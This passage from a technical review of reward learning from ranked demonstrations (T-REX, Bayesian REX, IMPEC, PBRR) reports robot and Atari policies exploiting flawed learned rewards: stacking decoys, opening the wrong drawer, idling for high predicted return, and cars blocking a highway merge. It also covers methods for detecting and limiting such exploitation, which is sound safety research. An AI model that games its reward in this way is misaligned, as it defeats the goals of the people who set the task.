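|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.80 | 17% | 34% | 66% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.75 | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| Other failure | 0.20 | 69% | 41% | 1% |

The reward correctly ranks success above opening the wrong drawer, but both outcomes become more common because they replace attempts with much lower rewards. If β decreases further, success eventually becomes the dominant outcome. When a reward ranks the wrong drawer above success, as Robometer did across the attempts in a second version of the drawer task, stronger optimization makes the problem worse.

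The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. Over 120 trials, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer did so 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true task completion. Success rose to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true task completion.

The explanation applies to any learned reward, although Robometer and RoboReward-8B are large models that judge many tasks, while a T-REX reward is fitted to a dozen demonstrations. In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the explanation to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the decoy more often. Training on Robometer raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

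## Methods for detecting and limiting exploitation

T-REX and D-REX train a policy on one learned reward as if it were correct, although many other rewards fit the same rankings. A policy that exploits an error in one of these rewards may score badly under the others. Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, samples thousands of rewards that fit the rankings and checks how similar a policy's scores are across them.

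### Sampling many rewards

The method has four steps:

1. **Learn features.** Train a neural network that turns each state into 64 numbers, φ(s). The training combines the T-REX loss with tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next state, the action between two states, or the time between two frames.
2. **Fix the features.** Freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). Only the weights w can still change.
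3. **Sample weights.** Start with random weights and repeatedly propose a small random change. Accept the change if it makes the rankings more probable. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
4. **Score a policy.** Run the policy 100 times and average its summed features, Φ. Its predicted return under each sampled reward is w · Φ. Record the mean of these returns and their 5th percentile.

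The likelihood in the third step is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all ranked pairs. Each demonstration's summed features stay the same, so testing new weights takes only a few multiplications. With 66 preferences, a laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes. On Atari, standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning for a single sample.

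The 5th percentile can separate policies that have the same mean return. Suppose half the sampled rewards for a walking robot give 1 per unit of distance, and the other half also subtract 1 per fall. A walk of 6 units without falls has a return of 6 under both kinds of reward. A run of 12 units with 12 falls has a return of 12 under the first kind and 0 under the second. Both behaviors average 6, but the 5th percentile is 6 for the walk and 0 for the run.

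### Atari scores

Brown and colleagues trained PPO policies either on the average of the sampled rewards or on the most probable one, using the same 12 ranked demonstrations per game as T-REX. The D-REX scores in the table come from the earlier experiments, which used different and generally better demonstrations without rankings.

| Game | Best T-REX demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | D-REX |
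|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 248 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 1,123 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games, and the version that used the average reward beat T-REX in three. Sampling may not explain those gains, because Bayesian REX also dropped the sigmoid that T-REX applies to its rewards. In Beam Rider, the policy did no better than the one that Brown and colleagues had trained only to survive, which scored 5,584.

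Neither version used the 5th percentile during training, so Bayesian REX is a way to check a finished policy. Brown and colleagues left training on the 5th percentile to future work.

### Tests on deliberately bad policies

The main test used an agent that does nothing and has a true score of 0 in every game. In some games, it survives until the emulator stops after almost 100,000 steps, so even a tiny predicted reward per step adds up to a large return. The table compares the idle agent's predicted returns with those of the strongest of four agents partly trained on the true reward.

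| Game | Trained agent, mean | Trained agent, 5th percentile | Idle agent, mean | Idle agent, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, the idle agent ranked first by the mean, but the 5th percentile made it possible to detect the problem. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean was enough to detect it. In Seaquest, doing nothing scored far above playing on both measures.

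In Breakout, this kind of caution can count against a high-scoring policy. The idle agent had a lower 5th percentile than three trained agents but a slightly higher one than the weakest, which scored 1.9 points. A policy trained on the most probable reward had a 5th percentile of −370, even though it scored 401 points. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations never reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings didn't rule out rewards for hitting only the lower ones. A low percentile can mean that a policy's behavior is bad or just that it is new, and a policy has to do something new to far exceed its demonstrations.

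A low percentile, such as the 5th, is also less reliable for policies trained on the learned reward. Brown and colleagues compared three Beam Rider policies over 2,000 steps. A policy from an earlier version of their method dodged enemy fire by moving left and right. It scored 2 points and had a 5th percentile of 10.2. A policy trained on the true reward scored 2,135 and had a 5th percentile of 19.5, so the percentile ranked these two correctly. But the policy trained on Bayesian REX's reward had the highest 5th percentile, 38.1, although it scored only 649.

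An earlier version, described in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), learned its features from the ranking loss alone and made a similar error in full games. In Beam Rider, a policy optimized for this version's average reward scored 879 and had a 5th percentile of 61.2, while a trained agent scored 2,619 and had a 5th percentile of 9.6.

Bayesian REX did better at ranking games that one researcher played in different ways. In Beam Rider, it correctly ranked good play above poor play, pretending to play while avoiding hits, and seeking out enemy bullets. In Space Invaders, it wrongly ranked hiding behind a shelter, which scored 0, above shooting only two columns of aliens, which scored 315. The hiding player had survived longer, and the ranking became correct when the researchers compared only the first 600 steps.

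### What the samples cannot reveal

Every sampled reward uses the same frozen features. Suppose the features for a kitchen robot record how many plates it racks but not how many it breaks. A policy that racks five plates and breaks none then has the same feature totals as one that racks five and breaks three. All 100,000 samples give the two policies equal returns, so comparing the samples can't reveal the difference, and neither can drawing more of them.

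The choice of features had a large effect. When Brown and colleagues learned features without the ranking loss, the resulting policies scored 0 in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider. They acknowledge that their bounds assume good features, accurate preferences and enough sampling, and that detecting a missing feature remains an unsolved problem.

Bayesian REX needs no more rankings than T-REX, but checking a policy requires running it in the environment. This is safe in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

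### Ensembles

Each member of an ensemble is trained as a complete network, so the members can learn different features. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns language models, lists three ways to combine the members' outputs: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Only the last two lower the reward when the networks disagree. The original T-REX robot experiments used the mean.

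Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five T-REX networks. In all five games, the ensemble predicted a lower mean return for the idle agent than for any other policy tested. But it was often wrong about policies that did play. In Beam Rider, its 5th-percentile return was lower for an agent that scored 2,665 than for one that scored 454. Policies trained on the ensemble's reward beat the best demonstration in four games but scored 0 in Seaquest, even though the ensemble had ranked the idle agent last in that game.

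Bakshi and Bose tested a cautious ensemble for planning with a learned reward, using the mean of five networks minus one standard deviation. With 500 labels from a program, this raised the return of a hard search on the drawer task from 504 to 801, and the robot opened the drawer in all ten attempts. With a person's labels, the return rose only from 216 to 261, and the drawer opened once. On the plate task, the return fell from 436 to 406.

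The networks in the ensemble shared many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the spread of the true errors by a factor of up to 2.8. An ensemble is easy to add to T-REX because it needs only extra computation, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize.

*UBP2* (2026) and *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) use disagreement in the opposite way, favoring uncertain behavior in order to explore it. This makes sense while people are still giving feedback that can correct mistakes. With a fixed ranking, it could lead the policy toward errors that no later feedback will correct.

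### Adding failures to the ranking

Once someone has seen a policy fail, they can record the failure and rank it last. After Bayesian REX failed to detect the idle agent in Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one 3,000-step recording of an agent doing nothing and sampled the weights again. The idle agent's mean return fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7, well below those of all four trained agents.

In Breakout, two recordings were added to the ranking. The policy that scored 401 was placed above the original demonstrations, and the idle agent was placed below them. The good policy's 5th percentile then rose from −370 to 289, while the idle agent's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. Adding a successful recording therefore helped correct the excessive caution about new behavior.

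These corrections require only one or two extra rankings and leave the rest of the method unchanged, so they largely preserve T-REX's appeal. But someone has to anticipate or observe the failure first. Brown and colleagues also didn't train new policies on the corrected rewards, so these tests show that known failures became detectable, but not that a new policy would avoid finding others.

### Broader data and better-chosen comparisons

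Ranking a wider range of trajectories can rule out wrong explanations of the rankings before anyone trains a policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies how to choose which recorded trajectories to rank. In some of its tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If most recordings end at the goal, a network may learn to reward still water, and the policy can collect reward by stopping anywhere.

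IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain) keeps an ordered list of trajectories. A Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights, selects the trajectory whose position in the list would be most informative. IMPEC finds that position through pairwise questions, then derives the trajectory's order relative to everything else in the list. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C without a direct comparison.

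The experiments compared IMPEC with ordinary preference learning on six small grid tasks. Both methods used the same number of questions on a given task (300 or 600, depending on the task). The table shows average true returns over five runs. The p-value is for the hypothesis that IMPEC does better.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
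| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a changing goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC did better mainly because fewer of its runs learned the wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed in two and ordinary preference learning failed in six (p = 0.082). The results are promising, but only one of the six task comparisons is significant at the 5% level.

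Asking more questions also helped ordinary preference learning, but it still had some failures with 900 comparisons and became as consistent as IMPEC only at 1,500. The researchers describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, counting only its 150 initial pairs. IMPEC also asked 150 sorting questions, so ordinary preference learning used five times as many questions in total.

T-REX already has a complete ranking, so it would gain nothing from derived preferences. It could gain from IMPEC's choice of trajectories, but that requires a large, varied pool and hundreds of answers instead of a dozen ranked recordings. No choice of comparisons can help if the pool contains no trajectory in which the water settles away from the goal. IMPEC may also be sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory in the ranking and create many false preferences. The tests used relatively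 little label noise.

Experiments by Bakshi and Bose give a rough idea of how much ordinary data may be needed. On the drawer task, a fitted trend suggests that with fewer than about 1,200 labels, even slight optimization of the learned reward does harm. On the plate task, it still did harm with 2,000 labels. Bakshi and Bose also proved that, for rewards linear in known features, the number of labels needed for a guarantee grows in proportion to how much more widely the planner's proposals vary than the labeled data.

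Another option is to collect more information about each comparison. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people also give a reason for each preference, and the program uses the text to identify which features matter. In the water example, a person could give the agent reaching the goal as the reason. The paper reports much less confusion than with existing methods. This approach could still use T-REX's small, fixed dataset, but each comparison would take more effort.

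### Asking again after optimization

The most direct remedy is to collect preferences on the optimized policy's behavior. Bakshi and Bose tested this without increasing the number of labels. They trained a drawer reward on 250 pairs, ran the planner with it, labeled 250 pairs from the resulting behavior, and trained again. A hard search then had a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. Labeling the planner's behavior helped more than any other remedy they tried, although a program supplied these labels.

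*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies the same idea to a hand-written reward. In its traffic task, the reward increases with average speed, so self-driving cars learn to block a highway entrance and keep other cars from merging. The paper's method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeatedly trains a policy, compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward.

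When the written reward ranks a pair of trajectories incorrectly, PBRR's loss favors lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's. It also discourages changes where the written reward already ranks pairs correctly. With an ordinary preference loss, the corrected reward became too high for some of the reference policy's poor actions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid task, with three runs each. By the end of training, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including preference learning with an ensemble and methods that penalize a policy for leaving the states that the reference policy visits. It also beat the reference policy on all four tasks. On three of them, the reference policy was a behavioral clone of recorded decisions, so these results are relevant to exceeding a demonstrator.

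However, the preferences came from the true reward and covered whole trajectories. A person would find it hard to judge an insulin trajectory, which lasts 5,760 steps. Longer training on the repaired reward also made the insulin policy worse eventually, so the repair didn't permanently prevent exploitation.

A T-REX reward could replace the hand-written one, though the researchers didn't test this. Either way, someone has to run policies that may be bad, judge them and retrain, perhaps several times. This gives up the convenience of ranking the demonstrations only once.

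### Limiting how far a policy can go

Training can also keep the policy close to behavior on which the reward is more reliable. TROFI does this by penalizing departures from recorded actions. Such a limit needs no new labels, but when the demonstrations are poor, setting it too tight keeps the policy near the demonstrator's poor level. A looser limit gives the policy more room to exploit the reward, and it is hard to choose the right setting without the true reward.

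Bakshi and Bose set the limit by checking the reward on the planner's own proposals. Their bound, described in the previous section, implies that a planner can count on an improvement of at least:

predicted improvement − σ · s

Here σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the proposed plans, and s measures how strongly the planner favors some plans over others. The rule sets the search strength to maximize this quantity. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the predicted returns, the planner doesn't search.

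To estimate σ, someone ranks 100 pairs of proposed plans. If the learned reward gives the same order for a fraction c of them, its estimated correlation with the true return is:

ρ = sin[π(c − 0.5)]

The rule sets σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the predicted returns. Agreement on 50% of pairs gives a correlation ρ of 0, so σ equals the full spread and the planner does not search. Agreement on 90% gives a correlation of 0.95, so σ is 31% of the spread and the planner can search fairly hard.

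The next table shows average true returns when the true reward ranked the 100 calibration pairs:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Hard search | Calibrated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 504 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 from a person | 898 | 216 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 436 | 959 |
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 262 | 357 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 356 | 539 |

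Calibration prevented most of the damage, and the robot arm completed its task in every attempt. But the return exceeded the cloned policy's only on Hopper. On the drawer task with the person's labels, the planner did not search. It also searched too little on the window task, where searching harder helps.

The result also depends on who ranks the calibration pairs. When the researcher who had labeled the drawer data ranked them, the planner relied too heavily on the reward and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 attempts. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded every time. Both researchers judged about 70% of the pairs to be ties, and correcting for those ties also raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. Calibration needs more comparisons than the 66 in a ranking of 12 demonstrations, preferably made by a second person.
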